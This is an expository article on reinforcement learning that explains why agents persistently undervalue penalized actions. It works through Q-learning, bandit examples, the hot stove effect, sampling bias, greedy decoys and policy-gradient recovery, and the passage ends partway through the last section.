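# Persistent undervaluation of penalized actions in reinforcement-learning agents

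## What is an undervalued action, and which data could correct its value?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, without being shown the right answers. It shifts toward the actions that have brought higher rewards. Because the agent gathers its own training data, anything that changes how it acts also changes what it can learn next. If an action is followed by a low enough reward (a penalized action), the agent takes it less often. If that low reward was misleading, the agent then has fewer chances to find out. The action can therefore remain undervalued, meaning that the agent's estimate of the action's value stays below its true value.

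### Action values and the bandit

*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) describes an agent that observes the state of its world, picks one action from a finite list, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The reward and the new state may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, usually a set of probabilities. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

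The action value, or Q-value, of action a in state s is the total future reward, discounted in this way, that the agent can expect if it takes a once and then follows a given policy π:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V^π(s′)]

Here R(s, a) is the average immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and V^π(s′) is the expected reward from s′ onward under π.

The same action has different true values under different policies. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a three-state example in which the policy changes which action is best. With γ = 0.9 and no exploratory moves, going right from one of the states is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9. If half of the agent's moves are exploratory, it sometimes takes a penalized action later on, and left becomes the better choice, at 58.8 against 58.6. So anyone claiming that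 an estimate is too low has to specify how the agent will behave afterwards. The usual standard of comparison is Q*, the action's value if the agent acts as well as possible from then on.

This complication doesn't arise in a bandit, a decision problem with one state in which the agent repeatedly picks an action and sees only that action's reward. *Multi-armed Bandits*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018), defines an action's value in this case as its average reward.

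The running example is a bandit with two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 0. Action B gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.6 and a penalty of −1 with probability 0.4, so its true value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which makes it the better action. An agent undervalues B if its estimate is below 0.2. If that estimate falls below 0 and the estimate for A is correct, the agent ranks B below A, and a greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest current estimate, chooses A.

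### How Q-learning changes an estimate

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. When the agent takes a in s, receives r and arrives in s′, it changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The entry moves a fraction α, the step size, of the way toward the target r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. In a bandit no state follows, so the target is just r.

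Watkins and Dayan write the rule in two cases, and the second matters most here: every other entry in the table stays exactly as it was. A low entry for an action rises only when the agent takes that action in that state again, however much it learns elsewhere. Sutton and Barto work out how fast an old estimate fades in a bandit with a constant step size. After n tries it still carries a weight of (1 − α)^n. At α = 0.1, seven tries bring the weight below one half and 22 tries bring it below one tenth. But n counts tries of this one action. If the agent spends the next million steps on something else, the weight does not move. (A neural network shares its weights among many actions, so there an estimate can drift without a new try.)

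Agents can also store their experience and rerun the update on it, a technique called experience replay (MIT lecture notes, *Reinforcement learning*, 2022). Replay can change an action's estimated value without the agent trying the action again, but it uses only old evidence. Watkins and Dayan note that reusing episodes biases the learner toward the sample of rewards and transitions it experienced. Whether this bias matters depends on why the estimate is low.

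### Deserved and undeserved low values

Some low estimates are right. In a task that Sutton and Barto call cliff walking, an agent crosses a grid, loses 1 point per step, and loses 100 points if it steps off a cliff, which also sends it back to the start. An agent that gives a low value to stepping off the cliff is correct, and further tries would lose 100 points each and only confirm the estimate.

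An agent can undervalue an action because it had bad luck when it tried the action, because the environment has since changed, or because it chose poor actions afterward. Each case requires different data to correct the estimate.

The simplest cause of undervaluation is bad luck. In an example from MIT, an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 but gives 0 on its first three tries. The chance of this is one in a thousand for a single action, but much higher for an agent learning about thousands of state-action pairs. Milder bad luck is common. Sutton and Barto ran a greedy agent on 2,000 randomly generated bandits with ten actions each, where the noise in a single reward was about as large as the typical spread between actions. The agent found the best action in only about a third of them. In the rest, its first samples of the best action were low, and it never tried that action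 again. This is an instance of the hot stove effect, the tendency of underestimates to last longer than overestimates.

More draws of the same action would correct an estimate that unlucky draws made too low. Off-policy data, which a different policy collected, works as well as the agent's own data if the payout odds are the same. Replaying the original draws does not reduce the error.

An accurate estimate can become an undervaluation when the environment changes. Sutton and Barto show this with a maze in which the only good route at first runs around the left side of a barrier. After 3,000 steps, a shorter route opens on the right, while the old one stays open. Their agent, Dyna-Q, which plans with a model of the maze learned from experience, never switched to the shortcut. Its model contained no opening on the right, so more planning made it less likely to explore there, and finding the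 opening by accident would have taken an unlikely series of exploratory moves. The example involves a barrier rather than a penalty, but an outdated estimate of a penalty would persist for the same reasons.

When an action that used to be penalized starts being rewarded, only data from after the change can correct its value, and older data slows the correction. If the agent averages all rewards equally, a thousand old penalties outweigh ten new successes. A constant step size gives recent rewards more weight, which is why Sutton and Barto recommend it for problems that change over time. The agent still has to try the action after the change to get those recent rewards.

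Clumsiness is harder to see because it has no counterpart in a bandit. An action's value includes later rewards, so later mistakes can lower the estimate for an earlier action. Suppose that action a gives no reward itself and leads to a state where one move gives +10, another gives −10, and either ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, the value of a under the best policy is 9. A beginner that picks the wrong move gets a discounted return of −9 after a, and an agent that learns from observed returns lowers its estimate of a accordingly. Q-learning gives partial protection, since its target uses the best estimate in the next state and ignores the blunder. But if the good move is still untried and its estimate is 0, the target for a is also 0, which is 9 too low. *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, notes more generally that with delayed rewards,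 early estimates may not rest on a random sample. Collecting more of the same clumsy experience would then only make the agent more confident in a wrong estimate.

In this case old data can be enough. Once the agent has learned some other way that the good move gives a reward of 10, it can replay its stored transition through a and get the correct target, 0.9 × 10 = 9, without taking a again. In an example from MIT, a robot must walk a ten-step hallway to collect a reward of 1,000. With α = 1, plain Q-learning carries the reward's effect back one step per trip, so the robot needs ten trips before the value of setting out rises from 0 to 387. Replaying the ten transitions of a single trip in reverse order would give the same value.

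Whether a low value caused by random moves is too low depends on whether the agent still makes them. On the cliff grid, Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning with Sarsa, an on-policy method, which learns only from the actions that the current policy has just taken. Sarsa's target uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, instead of the highest value among the possible next actions. Both agents have a one in ten chance of making a random move at each step. Q-learning learns the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and occasionally falls off. Sarsa learns a longer path away from the edge and earns more during training. Its low values for the edge are correct while the agent makes random moves, but they become too low once it stops. If the rate of random moves falls gradually to zero, both methods end up on the shortest path. But if the agent stops visiting the edge as well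 as making random moves, its old estimates are not updated and remain too low.

### Estimate and propensity

An action's estimated value can change without a change in its propensity, the probability that the policy takes the action, and vice versa. The estimate is stored in a table or in a critic, the part of an agent that predicts future reward. An agent that chooses uniformly at random keeps taking an action however low its estimate falls, so it keeps collecting the data that could raise the estimate.

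An agent's choice rule determines how much an underestimate reduces the data it collects about an action. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but, with a small probability ε, picks at random from all actions. With two actions and ε = 0.1, it takes the lower-rated action 5% of the time, whether that action's estimate is lower by 0.01 or by 1,000. A softmax rule instead makes an action's probability proportional to e^(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. *Exploration and Exploitation* calculates that, at a temperature of 1, the agent chooses an action whose estimate is lower by 2 about 14% as often as the other action. If the estimate is lower by 10, the agent chooses that action about once for every 22,000 times it chooses the other.

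Some agents have no estimate to correct. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, in the direction that raises expected reward. The simplest version in Sutton and Barto, the gradient bandit, stores a preference H for each action and applies softmax to the preferences. After taking action a and receiving r, it makes these changes:

H(a) ← H(a) + α (r − r̄)(1 − π(a))

H(b) ← H(b) − α (r − r̄) π(b), for every other action b

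Here r̄ is the average reward so far and π(a) is the probability of taking a. A reward below the average lowers the preference for a and raises all the others. The preference has "no interpretation in terms of reward", in the textbook's words, and adding 1,000 to every preference would leave the agent's behavior unchanged. In the running example, such an agent might take B once in a thousand steps yet contain no number comparable with 0.2. Strictly speaking, it has a low propensity for B rather than an undervaluation of B, but this can be just as harmful. Unlike table entries, its preferences also change when the agent takes other actions. Many agents combine this type of policy with a critic, whose estimate may not match the policy's propensity.

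### What the convergence theorems guarantee

For Q-learning with a table, there is a precise answer to how much data is enough. Watkins and Dayan proved that every entry converges to its optimal value Q*(s, a) with probability 1 if rewards are bounded and, for every state-action pair, the step sizes satisfy

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞ and α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

The subscripts count tries of that particular pair. An infinite sum of step sizes lets the estimate overcome any starting error, and a finite sum of their squares makes the steps shrink fast enough for the noise to die out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions, but a constant step size fails the second. If the agent stops trying an action after finitely many attempts, the first sum is finite and the guarantee no longer covers that action. Watkins and Dayan concede that requiring infinitely many tries of every pair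 may look like a strong demand, but add that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less under the theorem's conditions.

The theorem leaves open how an agent can keep trying every action and still end up behaving well. Singh and colleagues proposed two conditions, together called "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE). The agent must take each action infinitely often in every state it visits infinitely often, which rules out a purely greedy agent, and its policy must become greedy in the limit. Under these conditions, and with suitable step sizes, Q-learning and Sarsa both converge to the optimal values, and the agent's behavior converges to an optimal policy. An ε-greedy agent meets both conditions if ε = c/n, where n is the number of visits to the state and c is between 0 and 1.

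An agent can try an action infinitely often and still try it very rarely. With two actions and c = 0.5, the agent takes the lower-rated action on the nth visit with probability 0.25/n. If the same action stays lower-rated, the expected number of tries is 3.6 over the first million visits and less than 0.2 over the second million. The guarantee holds, but an agent could easily finish a finite training run with the low estimate still in place.

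The proofs also assume that the environment's probabilities never change, so they don't guarantee that an agent will correct an outdated penalty. Singh and colleagues note that an agent adapts more and more slowly as its exploration fades, while one that keeps exploring stays adaptable but never settles on fully optimal behavior. They also list successful systems that learned while choosing actions greedily, without any guarantee, including elevator controllers and the best backgammon program at the time.

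## Why are low estimates corrected less often than high ones?

An agent that overestimates an action keeps taking it, and the rewards lower its estimate toward the true value. An agent that underestimates an action takes it less often, so it receives fewer of the rewards that would raise its estimate. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a book chapter, uses restaurants as an example. People return to restaurants they liked and avoid those that served them a bad meal, so a good restaurant that had one bad night has little chance to win those customers back.

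Denrell and March argued that learning itself can produce behavior in people and organizations that is usually attributed to caution or resistance to change, because a learner that repeats what has worked becomes biased against risky and new options. *Hot Stove Effect*, a web page on this line of research, describes a study by Dittmar and Duchin (2016), which found that company managers who had earlier worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later took on less debt and invested less. This fits the hot stove effect, although a bankruptcy could also change how much risk a manager is willing to bear. A simple learning program doesn't have this ambiguity, and the size of the effect can be calculated.

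### Greedy choice between A and B

In the running example, A always gives 0, while B gives +1 six times in ten and −1 otherwise. Suppose a greedy agent estimates B's value as the average of the rewards B has given so far. It starts with an estimate of 0 for both actions and chooses B when they tie.

This agent takes B while the sum of B's rewards is 0 or higher. Once the sum reaches −1, B's average is negative, so A has the higher estimate and the agent switches to A. Since A always gives 0, neither estimate changes again, and the agent never goes back to B.

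To find how often this happens, let h be the probability that the sum ever falls one point below its present level. The next reward is −1 with probability 0.4, which is enough. With probability 0.6 it is +1, and then the sum has to fall by one point twice, which has probability h × h. So

h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The sum rises by 0.2 per try on average, so it does not always fall, which rules out 1. The probability is therefore 2/3 (in general, the probability of −1 divided by the probability of +1), so two thirds of these agents permanently abandon the better action.

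Most agents that give up on B do so after one try. Of all agents, 40% draw −1 on the first try and stop with that estimate. A further 9.6% stop after three tries with an estimate of −1/3, and 4.6% stop after five tries with an estimate of −1/5. The final estimate averages about −0.68 across all agents that give up on B. The size of the error doesn't affect what they do next, since they never take B again whether their estimate is −1/5 or −1.

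An action C with the odds reversed gives +1 with probability 0.4 and −1 with probability 0.6. Its true value is −0.2, so the agent's starting estimate of 0 is too high. For C, the equation becomes h = 0.6 + 0.4h², whose solutions are 1 and 1.5. A probability can't exceed 1, so every agent gives up on C, after five tries on average and with a total loss of exactly 1. The same rule always corrects a mistaken preference for C but leaves two thirds of agents wrongly rejecting B.

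A greedy agent is less likely to abandon an action with a large advantage. If B gave +1 with probability 0.9, only about 11% of agents would abandon it. If the probability were 0.51, 96% would abandon it, but each would lose only 0.02 per step on average.

Denrell and March observed that the bias weakens when a learner adapts more slowly, less precisely or with a less reliable memory. One way to slow the agent in the running example is to make it take B a set number of times before it compares the two actions. Ten compulsory tries reduce the share of agents that eventually abandon B from 67% to 41%, and a hundred reduce it to about 3.5%. Denrell and March also warned that these protections keep a learner longer with options that really are poor. A hundred compulsory tries of C lose 20 points on average, compared with one point for a plain greedy agent.

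The same failure can occur when A is also risky. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies bandits with two actions that both give 0 or 1 at random. It proves that greedy choice can settle on the worse action, which then gets all but a few of the choices, and that the probability of this is at least on the order of the gap between the two average rewards. (This is only a lower limit; in the running example the gap is 0.2 and the probability is 0.67.) According to the paper, the failure of greedy choice was previously known only in special cases and otherwise widely assumed. The paper also shows that making the agent pessimistic, to any degree, leaves the failure about as likely. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), drawing on later work, describes such failures as typical for bandits with any finite number of actions.

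### Less sampling is enough

A greedy agent stops taking B altogether. Many other agents keep taking a disappointing action, but less often. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) showed that this reduction is enough to produce the bias.

In his example, the payoffs of an option follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner draws two payoffs. If their average is positive, it draws ten more, and if their average is negative, it draws just one more. It then averages everything it has seen. No payoff is left out or distorted, yet the final averages have a mean of −0.141, and Denrell reports that 58.7% of them are below the true value of 0. (The exact share is 58.5%, whatever the standard deviation. His figures of 58.7% and, for noisier payoffs, 58.3% probably differ from it only through simulation error.)

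Low estimates are corrected less often because the first two draws carry more weight in the final average when they are low. If they average +1, the learner draws ten more payoffs with an expected value of 0, so its expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, the learner draws only one more, so its expected final average is −2/3. The two starting errors are equally large and equally likely, but the high one is averaged with ten new draws and the low one with only one. As a result, 37% of learners that start too high end up below 0, while only 20% of those that start too low end up above it.

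Denrell's first theorem extends this to payoffs with any distribution. Let u be the true mean, k the number of first draws, x̄ their average, and n the number of later draws, which may depend on x̄. The first draws carry a weight of w = k/(k + n) in the final average. New draws have an expected value of u however many the learner takes, so the expected error, given x̄, is w(x̄ − u). Averaged over all possible values of x̄, this gives

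average error = Cov(w, x̄)

where Cov is the covariance, which is negative if one quantity tends to be high when the other is low. When n is fixed, w is a constant and the covariance is zero. When a learner draws more after a good start, w is small for high values of x̄ and large for low ones, so the average error is negative. A learner that draws more after a bad start has the opposite bias and overestimates on average.

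A second theorem shows that more than half of the learners end up with estimates that are too low if payoffs are distributed symmetrically around a single peak. A third applies to learners that give recent payoffs more weight, like the constant-step-size agents described earlier, and assumes that their starting estimates are correct. Each new try reduces the weight of the old estimate, so a low estimate, which leads to fewer tries, again keeps more of its weight.

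For the two-level rule in Denrell's example, the average error is

−σ√k (n₊ − n₋) / [√(2π) (k + n₋)(k + n₊)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of draws after a good and a bad start. Noisier payoffs make the bias larger in proportion. With k = 2 and σ = 1, increasing the draws to 1,000 after a good start and 100 after a bad one reduces the bias from −0.141 to −0.005. But only the draws after a bad start can remove it. If the learner still draws just one payoff after a bad start, then extra draws after a good start make the bias worse, up to a limit of −0.188. If it draws none after a bad start and ten after a good one, the bias is −0.235. Denrell notes that the bias disappears in the long run as the number of samples grows, which is true only of learners that keep sampling options they think are poor.

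Real agents adjust their sampling after every reward, not just once. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves a similar result for any number of rounds. The main condition is that raising an action's observed average, with everything else unchanged, never makes the agent less likely to pick that action. (With three or more actions, the rewards of an action the agent passes over also must not affect which of the others it picks.) Under these conditions, the observed average reward for every action, including the best, is on average no higher than the true value, and it is strictly lower if the rewards affect how often the agent takes the action. Greedy and ε-greedy agents meet these conditions, as do agents that use confidence intervals to favor little-tried actions.

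The smallest example takes three rounds. Each of two actions gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent tries both once, then repeats the one that did better, or the first if they tie. If both actions give 1 half the time, the agent's average reward for each has an expected value of 0.4375, below the true mean of 0.5.

Nie and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations with three actions whose true values were 2, 1.5 and 1. The bias for the best action quickly went to zero under an algorithm that uses confidence intervals, but it leveled off at a negative value under greedy choice, because some agents dropped that action after poor early samples and never collected better ones. The bias for the other two actions could persist under either method. Because those actions were worse, persistently underestimating them does not necessarily reduce the agent's reward.

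These results are for learners that average their rewards. Averaging may cause the bias, because it treats an estimate from three draws like one from twelve. A Bayesian learner instead starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the option's possible values, and moves further from it the more data it has. Denrell proved that if the prior is correct, such learners have no bias on average, meaning that the mean final estimate across all of them equals the mean of the prior. This is because a learner that could expect its next set of draws to lower its estimate should already have lowered it.

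Most of these learners nevertheless end up below the prior mean when they sample more after a good start. In Denrell's simulations, the options' true values had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and learners again drew either ten more payoffs or one more. When each option's payoffs had a variance of 1, 53.4% of learners finished with a negative estimate, and when the variance was 5, 57.7% did, although only half of the options had negative true values. The estimates still balance on average because negative ones are based on less data and stay closer to 0, while positive ones are based on more data and can move further from it.

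Denrell describes these learners as underestimating relative to the average option. Relative to the true value of its own option, a Bayesian learner's estimate in this setting is too low exactly half the time. This is because, after any amount of data, its posterior gives equal probability to the true value being above or below the estimate, and these probabilities are accurate if the prior is correct.

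Banihashem and colleagues showed that even Bayesian agents get stuck on the worse action if they choose greedily. Such an agent can calculate that its estimate for B, based on a single draw, may easily be wrong, but it still takes B only if that estimate is the highest.

Q-learning also has an upward bias, because its target uses the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives separate upper limits on how long positive and negative errors can last, and the limit for positive errors can shrink more slowly. Lee notes that this difference between the limits need not appear in every run. The upward bias does little to raise the estimate of an avoided action, because a table entry moves toward its target only when the agent takes that action.

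### Exploration that fades

An ε-greedy agent's estimates converge to the true values if its exploration fades slowly enough. Haupt and Narayanan (2022) showed in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* that the agent's behavior can remain strongly biased even then.

They consider a safe action that always gives 0 and a risky one that gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have a true value of 0, so an unbiased agent would have no reason to prefer either. An ε-greedy agent that averages its rewards chooses the safe action with a probability that tends to 1. The theorem makes these assumptions:

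- The exploration rate ε_t at step t tends to 0, but the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃ + … is infinite.
- One action has a fixed reward, and no other action has a higher expected reward.
- The rewards of every other action have a continuous distribution that is symmetric around its mean. The result also holds for rewards of +1 and −1, as in the example.

The proof tracks the sum of the risky action's rewards (the paper's "advantage walk"). While the sum is positive, the agent takes the risky action by default, so the sum changes at almost every step. While the sum is negative, it changes only when the agent explores and picks the risky action. With ε = 0.01, the sum changes on 99.5% of steps when positive and 0.5% when negative. A stretch below zero therefore lasts about 199 times as long as a stretch above zero with the same number of changes.

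As time goes on, the sum's last crossing of zero gets further in the past. To be positive now, the sum must have stayed positive through a change at nearly every step since then. The probability that a symmetric random walk stays positive for n changes is roughly 1/√(πn), which is 5.6% for 100 changes and 0.56% for 10,000. A negative sum only has to stay negative through the few changes caused by exploration, so the probability that the sum is positive tends to 0.

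The agent's estimate for the risky action approaches the correct value of 0, but usually from below. When it chooses greedily, the agent picks the safe action whether that estimate is −0.001 or −1. It therefore takes the risky action less and less, even as the undervaluation shrinks toward zero.

Haupt and Narayanan ran simulations, each repeated 100 times, to see how far the result extends. With ε_t = 1/t, the agent also favored the safe action when the risky rewards were skewed, and when the rewards were not centered on 0. When even the safest of the good actions had a random reward, the agent still preferred lower risk, but not exclusively.

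An agent loses nothing by choosing the safe action when both actions have the same value. In another simulation, the safe action gave 0 and the risky one gave a reward drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1.2, so the risky action was better by 0.1 on average. The theory guarantees that the agent eventually prefers the better action, but in the simulation it avoided the risky action for a long time first.

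In the running example, suppose the agent has dropped B with a reward sum of −1 and now explores at the rate ε_t = 1/t, choosing B with probability 1/(2t) at step t. A single try has a 60% chance of bringing the sum back to 0, and the agent can expect to make one try by the time its total number of steps has grown about sevenfold. On average, though, it needs five tries to get back to 0, which it can expect only after its number of steps has grown about 22,000-fold. An agent that drops B at step 100 would reach that point after about 2.2 million steps. Even after the sum returns to 0, it has a two-in-three chance of falling back to −1.

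The paper suggests that its result could have consequences for lending. Applicants from groups that have had poorer access to credit may have more variable records, and an algorithm of this type could learn to turn them down even when they are as likely to repay as others. The paper does not test this on lending data.

They propose two corrections. The first, reweighting, divides each reward by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose the action at the time:

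reweighted estimate = (1/N) × the sum of r/√π

Here N is the number of times the agent has taken the action, r is a reward and π is the probability with which the agent made the choice that produced it. With ε = 0.01, a reward of 1 counts as about 1 while the agent favors the risky action and as about 14 otherwise. The sum changes 199 times less often when it is below zero than when it is above, but the squares of the changes are 199 times larger, so it varies equally fast on both sides. In the long run the sum is positive half the time, and the agent chooses each action half the time.

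The theorem behind this correction covers two actions with a true value of 0, one of them riskless. Its printed exploration rate, ε_t = t^(1/2+κ) with κ between 0 and 1/2, seems to be missing a minus sign, because ε_t is a probability and this formula exceeds 1 from the second step on. A related result in the paper's appendix has t^(−1/2+κ), and the simulations use t^(−0.49), which is the same formula with κ = 0.01. With the sign restored, the condition is that exploration falls more slowly than 1/√t. In the simulations, the correction failed both when exploration fell as fast as 1/t and when there was a third, inferior action.

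Importance weighting, which divides by π instead of its square root, removes the bias from the estimated rewards. In the paper's simulations, however, it made the agent prefer the risky action. An agent's choices can therefore be biased even when its estimates are right on average, because greedy choice depends on how often an action's estimate is the highest rather than on the average estimate.

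The second correction adds an optimism term, ρ√(log t / N), to the estimate of each action, as upper-confidence methods do. The term grows while an action goes untried. If ρ is large enough, the agent eventually chooses equally good actions equally often, however many there are. In the simulations, a value of 2 was enough, while 0.02 was too small to offset the effect of bad draws.

### When does a greedy agent escape?

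So far, the rewards from A have contained no information about B. If the agent knows of a connection between the two, taking A can also change its estimate for B, so even a greedy agent may correct an estimate of B that is too low. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when this happens.

The agent has a finite list of reward functions, each of which assigns an average reward to every action. One of these functions is the true one, but the agent isn't told which. After a few warm-up tries, it repeatedly finds the function that best fits all the rewards so far (by least squares), then takes the action with the highest average reward under that function.

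The agent can get stuck if the list of possible reward functions contains a decoy. A decoy is a false reward function that ranks an inferior action as best but gives the correct average reward for that action. An agent that adopts the decoy takes that action and receives the average reward it expects, so it has no reason to adopt another function. If the true function has no decoy on the list, the problem is called self-identifiable. In that case, learning the average reward of any inferior action is enough to show that it is inferior.

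The running example can illustrate both cases. Suppose the agent's list contains two functions:

| | Average reward of A | Average reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 0 | 0.2 |
| Decoy | 0 | −0.2 |

Under the decoy, A is the better action, but the decoy and the true function both give A an average reward of 0, so the agent can't tell them apart by taking A. If the decoy instead gave A an average of 0.1, A would still be the best action under it, but the agent would notice that A actually averages 0. That would rule out the decoy and leave only the true function, under which B is better, so the agent would go back to B without having received any new reward from it.

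Slivkins and colleagues proved that this distinction fully determines the outcome. They measure success by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with always taking the best action. Let K be the number of actions, and let Γ (the function gap) be the smallest nonzero difference between the average rewards that the true function and any other function on the list give to the same action.

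If the problem is self-identifiable, a greedy agent's expected regret after t steps is at most the number of warm-up tries plus (K/Γ)² times a term that grows like log t, so its average loss per step goes to zero. This is because once the agent has tried an inferior action enough times, the action's observed average is within Γ/2 of its true value. Only functions with the correct value for that action still fit well, and self-identifiability means that action isn't the best under any of them.

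If there is a decoy and the warm-up tries each action once, there is a positive probability that the agent takes the decoy's best action forever. This happens when the warm-up rewards from the other actions are close to what the decoy predicts and the average reward from the decoy's best action never strays far from its true value. These two events are independent and each has a positive probability, so there is a positive probability that both occur. Expected regret then grows in proportion to time.

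The proof guarantees only that the probability of failure is at least e^(−cK/Γ²), where c is an unspecified constant and Γ is now the gap between the decoy and the other functions. The paper acknowledges that this bound may be very small, and that much stronger guarantees exist for bandits without any known structure. For the table above, K = 2 and Γ = 0.4, so if c were 1, the bound would be about 4 in a million. With Γ = 0.1, it would be below 10^(−86). The actual probability of failure can be far higher. If each reward in the table's example has normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, as the paper assumes, the agent adopts the decoy whenever its one warm-up reward from B is below 0, which happens 42% of the time.

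Slivkins and colleagues show that any method would do well in self-identifiable problems as long as it avoids actions that its data have already shown to be inferior, so the success of greedy choice there is less impressive than it may seem. Decoys also exist for almost all problems in several standard families, including bandits in which the average reward is a linear function of an action's features and bandits in which the only known structure is that similar actions have similar rewards.

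The answer changes when circumstances vary between steps. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information, called the context, before each choice. In the linear version, each action has a list of features that depend on the context, and its average reward is a weighted sum of those features. The weights are the same for all actions, and the agent has to learn them.

Suppose there are two features, with true weights of 0.5 and 1. Action 1's first feature varies between −1 and 1, and its second is always 0. Action 2's features are always 0 and 1, so its average reward is 1, while action 1's is never more than 0.5. If bad luck during the warm-up leads the agent to estimate the second weight as −1, it expects a reward of −1 from action 2 and always takes action 1. Action 1's rewards don't depend on the second weight, so the agent never corrects its estimate.

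Suppose the second feature of action 1 also varies slightly, between 0 and 0.1. When it is 0.1, action 1 gives 0.1 more reward than usual on average, but the agent's mistaken weight leads it to predict 0.1 less. With enough tries of action 1, the agent will correct the second weight, and its estimate for action 2 will rise from −1 to 1 without the agent taking action 2 again.

The general result requires that features vary independently across actions and that each action's possible feature lists span the whole space. Under these conditions, the data from any policy determine all the weights, and there are no decoys. Small variations are enough, but they make learning slower. In earlier work on greedy choice with random variations of size σ, the upper bound on regret after T steps grows roughly as √T/σ.

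Varied contexts alone are not enough to correct low estimates. If the agent knows only that similar actions have similar rewards in similar contexts, its experience with one action affects its estimates only for close neighbors. Slivkins and colleagues found decoys for almost all problems of this type. An avoided action is safe from permanent neglect only if the rewards of the actions the agent does take depend on the same unknown quantities, and those actions vary enough to reveal them.

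The result extends to reinforcement learning with many states, where the agent plays one episode after another. The agent needs a finite list of models of the whole environment, including the true one, and picks the model that makes its observations so far most likely. A decoy here is a false model that correctly predicts everything the agent observes while it follows the policy that is best under that model. For example, an agent may wrongly expect a penalty behind a door, so that its best policy under that belief never opens the door. Its model is then a decoy unless something the agent sees elsewhere depends on what is behind the door.

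## Can a policy-gradient agent recover an action it has almost stopped taking?

The greedy agents in the previous section abandoned B because their estimate of its value was too low. A plain policy-gradient agent, such as the gradient bandit described earlier, has only a preference H for each action (also called a logit) and takes the action with probability proportional to e^H. This probability is never exactly zero, so the agent can always try a penalized action again, though it may take a very long time.

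### The push on a rare action

Without the average-reward term r̄, the gradient-bandit update changes H(a) by α r (1 − π(a)) when the agent takes a and receives r, and changes every other preference H(b) by −α r π(b). In the running example, A always gives 0, so taking A changes nothing and only tries of B move the preferences. With α = 1 and equal preferences at the start, three tries of B might go like this:

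| Reward from B | H(A) | H(B) | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 26.9% |
| −1 | 1.23 | −1.23 | 7.9% |
| +1 | 0.31 | −0.31 | 35.0% |

The success on the third try moves each preference by 0.92, while the first penalty moved it by 0.5. A try has more effect when the action is rare, because the update is scaled by 1 − π(a). But when B's probability is 7.9%, the agent takes 13 steps on average to try B again. If the third reward had been another penalty, B's probability would have dropped to 1.3% and the average wait would have been 75 steps, rising to more than 500 after a fourth penalty.

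The average change per step combines the size of the updates with how often they occur. Let r(a) be the true mean reward of a. The agent takes a with probability π(a), which changes H(a) by α r(a)(1 − π(a)) on average, and takes each other action b with probability π(b), which changes H(a) by −α r(b) π(a). Adding these up gives

expected change in H(a) = α π(a) [r(a) − Σ π(b) r(b)]

The term in square brackets is the advantage of a, the amount by which the action's value exceeds the current policy's average reward. The expected push on an action is therefore its probability times its advantage. This is the gradient of expected reward, so the agent's updates are unbiased. But the correct gradient is small for a rare action. When B's probability falls from 50% to 1%, its advantage rises from about 0.1 to almost 0.2, but the expected push on it becomes 25 times smaller.

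A given change in preference also has less effect on a small probability. As a result, if B starts at a small probability p, an agent that made the average update at every step would need about 2.5/(αp) steps to return B to 50%. With α = 0.01, that is about 27,000 steps from a probability of 1% and 253,000 from 0.1%. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) prove that in some bandits, the agent's expected loss stays at or above 90% of the gap in expected reward between the two best actions for a time inversely proportional to the best action's starting probability.

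Bad luck alone would hardly ever make B this rare for an agent with α = 0.01, because it would take about 280 more penalties than successes, and B succeeds more often than it fails. An outdated penalty is a greater danger for an agent that learns this slowly. Suppose B gave −0.2 on average until its probability had fallen from 50% to 1%, and then began to give +0.2. At each probability, the average update would be as large as before but in the opposite direction, so the recovery would take as long as the decline.

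### Algorithms that commit too fast

Chance can also lead an agent to take the same action many times in a row. Suppose A now always gives a reward of 0.8 and B always gives 1. Each time the agent takes A, A's preference rises and B's falls, although B is better. If the agent took A at every step, B's probability after t steps would be roughly 1/(1.6αt). These probabilities add up to infinity, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, so the agent is certain to try B eventually.

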